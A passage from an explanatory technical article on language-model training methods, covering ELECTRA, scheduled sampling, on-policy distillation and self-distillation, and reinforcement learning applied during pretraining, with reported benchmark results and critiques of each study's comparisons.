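ELECTRA was much more efficient than BERT, the model it was designed to improve on. BERT learns only from the 15 percent of tokens hidden during training, while ELECTRA's discriminator learns from every token. With the same computation, a small ELECTRA model scored 79.9 on the language understanding benchmark GLUE, and a comparable BERT model scored 75.1. OpenAI's original GPT scored 78.8 with eight times as many parameters as the small ELECTRA model and about 30 times the computation. After pretraining, the developers discard the generator.

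So sampled tokens can be very useful in pretraining. The inertness claim covers only next-token prediction, and ELECTRA shows that it would be false of pretraining tasks in general. ELECTRA also avoids the problem that Huszár found. When "ran" replaces "sat", scheduled sampling still trains the model to predict the original next word, while ELECTRA trains it to detect the replacement, a task that has a correct answer.

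### Scheduled sampling in 2026

Scheduled sampling is still used for specialized training after pretraining. *AURAL* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-pass version to speech models that reason in hidden states instead of written words to reply faster. In the first pass, the model reads the correct states and predicts the next ones. In the second, it reads samples from those predictions, and the weight on this pass's loss rises over the first 500 updates. The samples are vectors rather than tokens and change smoothly with the model's output, so the team can pass the gradient through them. Without this step, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of spoken dialogue fell from 68.63 to 66.82 percent, and the model failed to end its reasoning properly in 1.2 percent of cases instead of none. Each figure comes from a single training run.

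Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, found the opposite in a different setting. Their system searches a very long document for several passages that together answer a question, picking one at a time. An earlier system trained its later picks on its own earlier ones, including mistakes. Hu and Ji compared it with a matched model trained on the correct earlier passages. With 400,000 passages to choose from, the earlier system rated a wrong passage above the right one for 12 percent of the test questions, compared with 4 percent for the matched model. They attribute the difference to noise in the training signal, because after a wrong pick the model has to learn the next step from a history that doesn't lead to it. They returned to training on true prefixes, and their system still worked when it had to build on its own picks in use.

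The large pretraining runs of Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4, described earlier, feed the model stored tokens only. Other developers may do something different, since the leading companies publish few details of how they train. The extra training time alone would discourage developers from putting model tokens in the input. In the dialogue experiment, a single extra pass made training take about a third longer. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose main pretraining stage needs about 17 days of computing at the reported speed, that would mean roughly six more days. The loss would also have the wrong optimum for open-ended text, and in Duckworth and colleagues' tests, the benefit had mostly faded by the time models reached 210 million parameters.

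## Distillation and self-distillation

Scheduled sampling puts the model's own tokens in the input but still scores the model against the stored text, which is how it ends up training "the cat down down". Distillation offers a way around this problem, because it brings in a second model that can predict what should follow any prefix, even one that no person has written. Researchers call the second model the teacher and the model in training the student. (In "teacher forcing", by contrast, the teacher is the stored text.)

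Only some forms of distillation use the student's samples in training. The table sorts the main forms by where the prefix and the target come from.

| Method | Prefix | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Stored text | Next token of the stored text |
| Distillation on stored text | Stored text | Teacher's probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | Teacher | Teacher's next token |
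| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities |
| On-policy self-distillation | Student | Probabilities from the same model, given extra information |

"On-policy" means that the current version of the student wrote the text it trains on. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies this definition strictly, so text from an earlier version of the student no longer counts as on-policy, even if the teacher scores it again.

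### Matching a teacher on stored text

In the simplest form, teacher and student read the same stored passage, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on one of Google's families of open models, gives the loss at one position as

−Σᵥ P_T(v | c) log P_S(v | c)

where c is the prefix, v runs over the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is cross-entropy with a full distribution as the target instead of a single token.

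Suppose the teacher's probabilities after "the cat" match the corpus frequencies in the earlier example: 0.5 for "sat", 0.3 for "down" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. The gradient at a single occurrence is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, so it equals the average gradient that ordinary pretraining reaches only over many occurrences. This removes much of the noise, but the student would learn a bad teacher's errors just as efficiently.

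The stored next token, "sat", doesn't enter this loss. It still becomes the next input, so the stored text determines every prefix. The student samples nothing and still processes the whole passage in one parallel pass.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind pretrained all the Gemma 3 models with distillation, using between 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 14 trillion for the largest. At each position, the training program samples 256 of the vocabulary's about 262,000 entries, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It then sets the probabilities of all other entries to zero and rescales those of the 256 so that they add up to one.

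In a smaller example, if the program kept two of the four words and drew "sat" and "down", the target would be 0.625 for "sat" and 0.375 for "down". If it drew "sat" and "cat", the target would be 0.833 for "sat" and 0.167 for "cat". The two targets give different gradients and therefore different weights, so random draws from a language model do affect the pretraining of Gemma 3.

This refutes the broad claim that no sampled token affects pretraining, but not the inertness claim, which concerns only tokens sampled from the model being trained. Here the sampled tokens come from the teacher, and they never enter a prefix. Changing the teacher's sampling seed would change the student's weights, but logging samples from the student would not.

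Distillation doesn't require random draws either. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes continued pretraining in which teacher and student read the same stored sequence and the program keeps only the teacher's k largest logits, a selection that involves no randomness. The list is cut because storing and moving full lists of teacher logits takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. Keeping 256 of 262,000 entries shortens the list about a thousandfold. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says only that pretraining was similar to Gemma 3's, so the newer models probably use distillation too.

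### Training on the teacher's text

A developer can also have the teacher generate complete responses, save them, and train the student on them with ordinary cross-entropy loss. If the teacher sampled "ran" after "the cat", the student's target is "ran", and its next prefix is "the cat ran". The teacher's samples now supply both the student's input and its targets.

The student trains on this stored text with ordinary teacher forcing. The method also works when a developer can get text from the teacher but not its probabilities. However, a single sampled token carries less information than a full distribution, so the training signal is noisy again.

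Neither of these methods deals with exposure bias, because the student never practices on its own prefixes.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores every token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out a general version, in which one training step on the student's text goes like this:

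1. The program takes a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The student continues each prompt by free-running generation. Such a continuation is called a rollout.
3. The student and the teacher each read the prompt and the rollout, and compute probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. The program measures how far apart the two distributions are at each position, averages the results, and updates the student's weights.

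Only the second step has to run one token at a time. The teacher generates no tokens, so it can score a whole rollout in one forward pass.

A common measure of the difference is the reverse KL divergence. For a prompt x and a rollout y, the objective is

L(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} Σₖ KL[π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σᵥ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

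In the running example, the reverse KL after "the cat" is about 0.22. The forward KL, which swaps the student and the teacher, is about 0.23.

The two measures can differ much more. Greenblatt's model, which gives 1 percent to a token that never occurs, adds only about 0.01 to the usual loss. If a teacher gives that token a probability of one in a million and the student is otherwise accurate, the reverse KL is about 0.08, eight times as much. Huszár preferred reverse KL but considered it impractical to minimize directly. It requires a probability for whatever the model generates, which a corpus can't provide. A teacher can provide one, though it's only the teacher's estimate. Forward KL penalizes a student more for giving too little probability to text the teacher might have written. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

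The student now learns from prefixes that contain its own sampled tokens. After "the cat", it samples "down" 61 percent of the time and then has to predict what follows "the cat down". The teacher might give "the" a high probability there, as in "the cat down the road". If the student had sampled "sat", it would have trained on "the cat sat" instead and received no signal from the teacher about "the cat down". The prefixes it trains on therefore change as training changes its probabilities.

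Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling, in which the target belonged to a different prefix from the one the model was given, doesn't apply to this arrangement. The teacher is given exactly the same prefix as the student, so a student that matches the teacher everywhere has a loss of zero.

### Whether gradients pass through the draw

Agarwal and colleagues do not pass gradients through the student's sampling, which they say keeps training stable and efficient. The update treats the rollout as fixed text. It improves the student's predictions at the prefixes in the rollout, but does not account for how the student's parameters affected which prefixes were sampled.

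A program can still estimate how changing the odds of a token would affect everything that comes after it. Song and Zheng describe a method called MiniLLM that does this. Its ideal gradient is

∇L = −E[Σₜ (Rₜ − 1) ∇ log π_θ(yₜ)]

where Rₜ is the sum of log(π_T / π_θ) for the drawn tokens from position t to the end, each probability depending on the prefix before it. An early token therefore gets credit if the student and the teacher agree about the text that follows.

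This incentive, which pretraining lacks, can produce the kind of dull, repetitive text that janus described. According to Song and Zheng, the reverse KL can keep falling while the student learns to write repeated, short or meaningless responses, unless training mixes the teacher's choices into the sampling and corrects for response length.

Another version of on-policy distillation takes less compute because it uses only the token the student drew. The program computes r = log(π_T / π_θ) for that token, treats r as a constant, and uses −r log π_θ as the loss. If the student draws "down", r is −0.71 and the update makes "down" less likely. If it draws "sat", r is 0.80 and the update makes "sat" more likely. The draw therefore determines the direction of the current update as well as the next prefix. A negative r doesn't identify a better word, and a good word to which the student gives almost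 no probability is rarely drawn, so training does little to raise its probability.

### What on-policy distillation needs

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on T5, an older family of Google models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the students, their method produced gains over the starting model that were 2.1 times as large as those from the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic problems.

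Their students had already trained on the tasks. The method assumes a student that can write adequately, because a teacher's predictions are of little use after gibberish. Song and Zheng report that even with competent students, a teacher becomes less able to continue a mathematical solution correctly as the part written by the student gets longer.

This requirement fits how developers use the method, mostly after pretraining. Google DeepMind cites Agarwal and colleagues for the distillation it used after Gemma 3's pretraining. The models also learned from a teacher during pretraining, but there the teacher's probabilities were for stored text.

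### One model as student and teacher

On-policy distillation usually requires a teacher that is better than the student. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher, and give it the answer when it acts as the teacher. They call the method on-policy self-distillation (OPSD).

One of their examples asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. As student, the model reads only the problem and writes an attempt. As teacher, it reads the problem, a reference solution that arrives at 14, and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It then reads the student's attempt and gives probabilities for each next token, but writes nothing itself. The loss is

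L(θ) = E_{ŷ∼p_S} Σₙ D[p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁)]

where y* is the reference solution, ŷ is the student's attempt, and D is the chosen divergence. Gradients pass only through the student's probabilities. Although the two roles begin with the same weights, Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher fixed at the initial weights because this made training more stable.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Supervised training here means teacher forcing on reference solutions written by a stronger model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

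| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD clearly helped the smallest model. For the two larger models, it beat GRPO only when its best checkpoint was chosen, and after a fixed 100 steps it was slightly behind GRPO's best. OPSD needed much less sampling, with one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight rollouts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

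On one set of problems, forward KL raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.7 to 41.1 percent after 100 steps, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0. Training also required a limit on how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss, because differences over stylistic words otherwise outweighed differences over the mathematics. Comparing full distributions worked better than comparing only the sampled tokens. Within eight attempts, the 4B model solved 84.1 percent of the problems from one contest when trained on full distributions and 82.1 percent when trained on sampled tokens alone.

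### Whether the answer is what helps

Several later studies cast doubt on the natural explanation for these gains, which is that the student learns something from the solution shown to the teacher.

Qwen3 models can either think at length before they answer or respond directly. In Zhao and colleagues' preferred setup, the teacher was in thinking mode while the student responded directly, so the two differed in more than their access to the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, varied thinking mode and access to the solution separately in Qwen3 models of three sizes. The largest gains came from pairing a thinking teacher with a student that didn't think, and teachers that saw only the problem often did at least as well as those that also saw the solution. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve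 reasoning?*, likewise found that seeing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities.

Thinking mode can't be the full explanation. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) found gains even with thinking switched off for both the teacher and the student. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the solution was not a hint. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest.

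| What the teacher reads besides the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 23.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 |
| The final answer only | 18.7 |
| The solution to the same problem | 30.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8 |
| That solution with an error in it | 36.0 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 |

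The teacher evidently doesn't need to see the answer to the current problem. A substantial worked example seems to make the teacher write mathematics in a better way, which the student then learns. The second row is odd because a teacher that is given nothing extra to read should have very little to teach, yet the training ruined the model. Ichihara and colleagues also saw performance deteriorate in longer runs and could not explain it. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but the drop to 1.2 and the similar results with and without the right solution are hard to dismiss.

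Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt by the student and any error messages. SDPO had clearly outperformed GRPO on programming in earlier results, but that evaluation reused the training problems. On separate test problems, SDPO lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. An 8B model trained on chemistry reached 77.7 percent in that subject with SDPO and 68.9 percent with GRPO. In other subjects and tool use, it lost an average of 16.6 points with SDPO and gained an average of 1.6 with GRPO.

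### Models that stop doubting

Self-distillation can be especially harmful to models that already reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that it made them worse at long reasoning. Ordinary on-policy distillation from a larger teacher helped, but letting that teacher see privileged information reversed the gains.

The likely reason is that a teacher given the solution has no need to reconsider. When a student writes "wait" halfway through a solution and reconsiders, an ordinary teacher may assign the word a reasonable probability, but a teacher given the solution assigns it a low one. The update then makes the student less likely to reconsider, even though it will later have to work without the solution and catch its own mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found fewer signs of checking, backtracking and hedging after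 this training, even after allowing for shorter responses.

Two other studies suggest the same. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) counted ten such expressions in the output of the 1.7B Qwen3 model. When both roles were in thinking mode, their rate dropped sharply and accuracy fell with it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can substantially harm reasoning even when all the training examples are correct.

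These failures concern the training target. The student generates the prefixes, as the method intends, but the teacher predicts the continuation with a worked solution in its context. Those predictions can be a poor guide for a student that doesn't have the solution.

### When to update the teacher

A teacher that stays at the initial weights may eventually limit how much the student improves. The obvious remedy is to periodically copy the student's current weights into the teacher. The student's samples then affect the target as well as the prefix, because training on them shaped the weights the teacher now uses.

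In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules with an 8B Qwen3 model on chemistry questions. The teacher also received feedback on the student's attempts.

| Teacher update | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | Run failed |
| Every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.669 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.629 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| Never | 0.697 |
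| Every step, moving 4 percent of the way | 0.713 |

When the teacher was updated at every step, the model's responses grew to nearly 17,000 tokens by step 14. By then the teacher was almost identical to the student, so it could no longer correct the student's drift.

Updating the teacher every 50 steps looked best in shorter runs, but when Guo and colleagues extended the run to 300 steps, accuracy fell to zero around step 189. They attribute this to an update that happened to copy the student while it was behaving badly, after which the teacher reinforced that behavior. Their method updates the teacher only after a minimum wait, and only if the student's rewards have improved and its longest responses aren't unusually long. It updated three times in 300 steps and finished at 0.806, compared with 0.713 for the gradual moving average.

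The results don't establish that a moving teacher is better. Scores in the short runs vary without much pattern between 3 and 20 steps, and the main 300-step comparison doesn't include a fixed teacher. Zhao and colleagues preferred a fixed teacher, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports the same preference in its own comparison. But it is fairly clear that a teacher shouldn't follow the student closely.

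### On-policy distillation in mid-training

In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought on-policy distillation closer to pretraining by using it for mid-training. In mid-training, developers continue to train a pretrained model on specialized text, normally with the same next-token loss. The student was the 1.7B Qwen3 base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as a chatbot. The teachers were the 4B and 14B base models, and the corpus was a billion tokens of mathematical web text.

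Starting a rollout at every position would have taken too much compute, since 512-token continuations at a billion positions would come to 512 billion tokens. The team instead used a small model to mark the 5 percent of positions in each document where its next-token predictions were least certain. They kept at most one of these positions per 512 tokens, and further trimming left 435,049 starting points. The student took up to 1,024 tokens of stored text before each point as context and generated up to 512 tokens of its own. The teacher scored the 16 tokens to which the student assigned the highest probability at each position, and a reinforcement learning algorithm turned the scores into updates.

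The stored text supplied only the openings, so the student never learned how the original documents continued, as it would have in ordinary mid-training.

The table shows results on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. "Average" is the percentage of attempts that were correct, and "any" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Model | MATH-500, average | MATH-500, any | Minerva, average | Minerva, any |
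|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before mid-training | 18.5 | 76.6 | 4.7 | 30.5 |
| After next-token training | 1.5 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| After distillation, 4B teacher | 30.5 | 82.8 | 7.0 | 34.9 |
| After distillation, 14B teacher | 29.9 | 82.4 | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| 4B teacher | 21.3 | 84.8 | 5.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B teacher | 68.6 | 94.2 | 24.0 | 51.5 |

The collapse under next-token training may be partly due to its learning rate, which was ten times as high as the rate for distillation. A high learning rate can damage a model that is already good, so the comparison isn't a fair test of teacher forcing. The same next-token recipe helped a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, raising its average on MATH-500 from 1.1 to 6.2 percent. Showing how much of the damage came from the method would require a next-token run at the lower rate.

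The gain over the starting model doesn't depend on that comparison, but it's less clear what the student learned. Its average on MATH-500 ended up higher than its 4B teacher's, and most of the improvement came in the first 100 of 1,699 steps. The grading program looked for a final answer in a particular format, so the student may have learned more about finishing its solutions properly than about new mathematics. The choice of starting points did matter. With the 14B teacher, the best average on MATH-500 was 31.9 percent when rollouts began at uncertain positions and 25.3 percent when they began at predictable ones.

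Zheng and colleagues report using four to eight older Nvidia GPUs (A100s or A800s), but not how long training took. The run with the 4B teacher took 1,699 steps on four GPUs, which works out to about 256 rollouts per step, or at most 131,000 sampled tokens. Generating those tokens takes about 512 sequential forward passes. By comparison, a step of the smaller Olmo 3 model covers 4.2 million tokens, and each sequence needs only one forward pass.

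The rollouts total at most 223 million tokens, about a nine-thousandth of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smallest Gemma 3 model, and the student had already been pretrained. Using the method from the start of pretraining would be harder than scaling it up, because a new model generates nonsense and a teacher's predictions of how nonsense should continue aren't useful. A developer training the most capable model yet would also have no better model to use as a teacher. Self-distillation is meant to remove this second obstacle, but so far it works unreliably even on models that have finished pretraining.

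## Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student generates. Reinforcement learning can use just one number, called the reward, for a whole piece of sampled text. Developers normally use it after pretraining, for example to reward correct answers to mathematics problems. Since 2025, several teams have tried using it earlier, often with rewards derived from the same stored text as ordinary pretraining.

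### A reward on sampled text

Let x be a prefix, y a text that the model samples after it, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and the sum runs over every text it could write. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = E_{y∼π_θ}[R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

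The policy gradient is the average, over texts sampled from the model, of each text's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. The program estimates it by sampling some texts and computing their rewards, then uses the estimate to make each text more probable in proportion to its reward. The reward can come from an exact comparison, another model or a person, because no gradient has to pass through the reward.

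Ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning both use the gradient of a log-probability, but pretraining computes it for the stored text and reinforcement learning for a sample y. Deleting the sampler therefore leaves pretraining unchanged but stops reinforcement learning, because without y there is nothing to reward and no log-probability to differentiate. Summing over all possible texts isn't a feasible substitute, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Changing the sampler's seed would also change the weights in reinforcement learning.

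In the earlier example, after "the cat", the model gives "down" a probability of 0.61 and "sat" 0.225, and the stored text continues with "sat". Suppose the model samples one token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the stored token and 0 otherwise. If it draws "down", there is no update. If it draws "sat", the update is the same as in ordinary pretraining. The average update is therefore only 0.225 times as large. When the true token is improbable, this reward produces almost no update on average, whereas cross-entropy produces its largest updates.

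Most of the methods below use GRPO or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of texts for each prefix, subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two samples out of eight match, each gets a value of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight miss, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prefix. The chance that all eight miss is 13 percent for "sat" and 92 percent for a true token with a 1 percent probability.

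Every token in a sample shares the credit for the sample's reward, including tokens from long before the part that earned it. This training is not consequence-blind in janus's sense, because an early token becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a reward later in the sample. What the model samples also limits what it can learn, since text it never samples can't earn a reward.

Researchers published four main designs between June 2025 and January 2026. Reinforcement Pre-Training, by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, rewards correct guesses of the next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, rewards predictions of whole sentences. *RLP*, by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia, rewards thoughts that make the true next token more probable. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues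 (2026), describes Meta's self-improving pretraining, in which a second model judges sampled continuations.

| Design | What the model samples | What the program scores it against | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Reasoning and a guess | Stored continuation, exact match | A finished 14B reasoning model |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning and a sentence | Stored continuation, same meaning | Pretrained 3B to 8B models, after instruction tuning |
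| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | A thought | Probability of the stored next token | Pretrained 1.7B and 14B models, and unfinished 12B ones |
| Tan and colleagues | A 128-token continuation | A judge model's opinion | A pretrained 1.4B model, or random weights |

### Guessing the next token after thinking

In Dong and colleagues' method, the model is given a stored prefix and generates a long chain of reasoning about what might come next, followed by a guess. When one text about vectors is cut off after "we can go over some", the candidates in the model's reasoning include "examples", "steps" and "methods". The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning isn't added to any later prefix, so the next prediction also starts from stored text.

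The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output, but it was bad at this task at first. The team tried seven prompts, and depending on the prompt, at least one of eight attempts was right at only 8.5 to 19 percent of positions. Most groups of eight would therefore have given no signal initially. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and the team used a small model to filter out the many tokens that are easy to predict without reasoning.

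The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on held-out problems, at three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, most probable token | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, after reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, after reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Most of the improvement in the reasoning rows only recovers what the starting model could do without reasoning, so the net gain is three to four points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent.

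Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. Its accuracy on a set of difficult questions fell from 51.2 to 10.7 percent, while their method raised it to 56.3 percent. Next-token training on short written solutions may have taught the model to stop reasoning at length, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would perform on a model that hasn't learned to reason.

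Like the earlier rule that awarded a point for each match, this method trains a model to make its best guess, not to give accurate probabilities. Accuracy scores do not show this drawback.

It also takes a lot of compute. Each prediction uses eight samples of up to 8,192 tokens. Scoring one stored token can therefore require sampling 65,536 others, whereas ordinary pretraining scores nearly every token it processes.

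### Predicting a sentence

In Li and colleagues' method, the model predicts a whole sentence from either all the text before it or that text plus the sentence after it. A second model then judges whether the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

At first, a prediction had to match the meaning of exactly one stored sentence. This was too strict, because some sentences contain a single formula and others most of a solution, and the model's predictions often covered several sentences. Accepting any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation made training more stable and improved the results.

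The method needs a model that can follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned each pretrained model on instruction data. The method then raised the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 77.8 to 80.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 59.7 to 64.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some gains are harder to interpret, such as a small Llama model's rise from 16.7 to 28.3 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so much of this gain could come from answering in the right format.

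The results on the AIME mathematics contests show how far the method overlaps with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems.

| Training after instruction tuning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Sentence prediction | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Sentence prediction, then correct answers | 29.9 | 29.0 |

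Sentence prediction alone did about as well as rewarding correct answers, and combining the two added only one or two points. Sentence prediction has the advantage of not requiring problems with known answers, although the team's mathematics data did include curated questions and answers.

Li and colleagues sampled eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens for each sentence and called the judge once for each response. They did not compare the method with next-token training on the same text or with the same compute, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reward and how much from further training.

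### Rewarding a useful thought

In RLP, the model doesn't have to guess the next token. It samples a thought c, and the program measures how much the thought helps it predict the stored token xₜ:

r(c) = log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

Here x₍<t₎ is the stored prefix, and p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts without a thought. If "sat" has a probability of 0.225 without a thought and 0.45 with one, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If the thought lowered the probability to 0.15, the reward would be −0.41.

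The reward, averaged over the text's actual continuations, equals the reduction in cross-entropy. It therefore favors accurate probabilities, as the logarithmic score does and an exact-match reward does not. It also gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a group of thoughts even if all of them fail. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four thoughts made the prediction worse, but the last two did less harm than average, so the update makes them more probable.

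The program treats the reward as a constant and updates the weights only through the thought's tokens, so the stored token affects training only through the reward. The paper's introduction describes alternating these updates with ordinary next-token training, but its method section leaves out the next-token loss. Without the sampler, the version in the method section would have no training signal, even though the stored token would still be there.

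RLP is unusual among the four designs in having a comparison at equal compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 200 steps and tested it on mathematics and science.

| Training | Stored text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token training, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next-token training, equal compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
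| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

By their estimate, RLP used as much compute as next-token training on 35 times as much text. The difference per scored token is far larger, because they applied the reward at only one random position per document. RLP scored about 102,000 tokens over 200 steps of 512 documents each, so each scored token took about as much compute as ordinary training on 59,000 tokens.

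In another test, an RLP step took 12.5 seconds and an ordinary step with the same number of documents took 5.5, a ratio of 2.25. This ratio understates how much longer RLP takes per scored position, because an ordinary step scores nearly every position in its documents and an RLP step scores fewer.

A gain of 5.3 points over the equal-compute run is substantial, but the baseline may have been weak. Its learning rate was at most 10⁻⁶ and its batches held 6 million tokens, so the run on 170 million tokens made only about 28 updates. A higher learning rate or smaller batches might have narrowed the gap.

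The model needed long thoughts to improve. With thoughts limited to 512 tokens, the trained model scored 24.7 percent, below the 34.0 percent it scored before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens it scored 42.2 percent, and doubling the limit again made almost no difference.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP for 250 million tokens to an unfinished 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. They compared it with the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training, then gave both versions the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The next table shows average scores before and after this further training. The smaller Qwen3 model's scores come from a run on a billion tokens of mixed pretraining text.

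| Model | Before, next-token only | Before, with RLP | After, next-token only | After, with RLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron, 12B | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The gains from RLP persisted after later training, but they shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 for Qwen3 and from 18.5 to 2.8 for Nemotron, which does not support the paper's claim that they compound. Ordinary later training evidently produces much of the same improvement as RLP.

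RLP also worked on a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint, from 4 trillion tokens into training. Training it on another billion tokens with RLP raised its overall score from 12.1 to 24.1. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 29.6 to 81.4 percent, while accuracy on MMLU rose only from 11.6 to 13.1 percent. Both MMLU scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

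### Letting a judge choose the continuation

The designs described so far reward agreement with the stored text, but Tan and colleagues' method can score the model's own version higher. It splits each stored passage into a prefix and the 128 tokens that follow. The candidate continuations can include the original text, samples from the model being trained, and a rewrite by another model. A judge model scores them for quality, factual accuracy or safety.

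The team used two kinds of update instead of the plain policy gradient. One, called online DPO, raises the probability of the best candidate relative to the worst. The other applies the ordinary next-token loss to the best candidate. If that candidate is the original text, the second update is the same as an ordinary pretraining step, although it still depended on the samples ranking lower. Early in training the samples usually lose, but they win more often as the model improves.

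Tan and colleagues first continued training a pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with 16 samples per prefix. When trained for quality, the model produced continuations that beat the original model's in 86.3 percent of comparisons, while a model given further next-token training won 49.0 percent. However, GPT-OSS-120B judged these comparisons and had also chosen the winners during training, so the result partly measures how well the trained model learned to produce text that this judge rates highly. The average score on standard benchmarks rose more modestly, from 47.6 to 50.8.

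They also trained the same design from random weights for 21,000 steps, with one sample per prefix. The win rates below are against the original pretrained Llama model.

| Training from random weights | Wins, ordinary prefixes | Wins, unsafe prefixes | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Next-token, rewritten text | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
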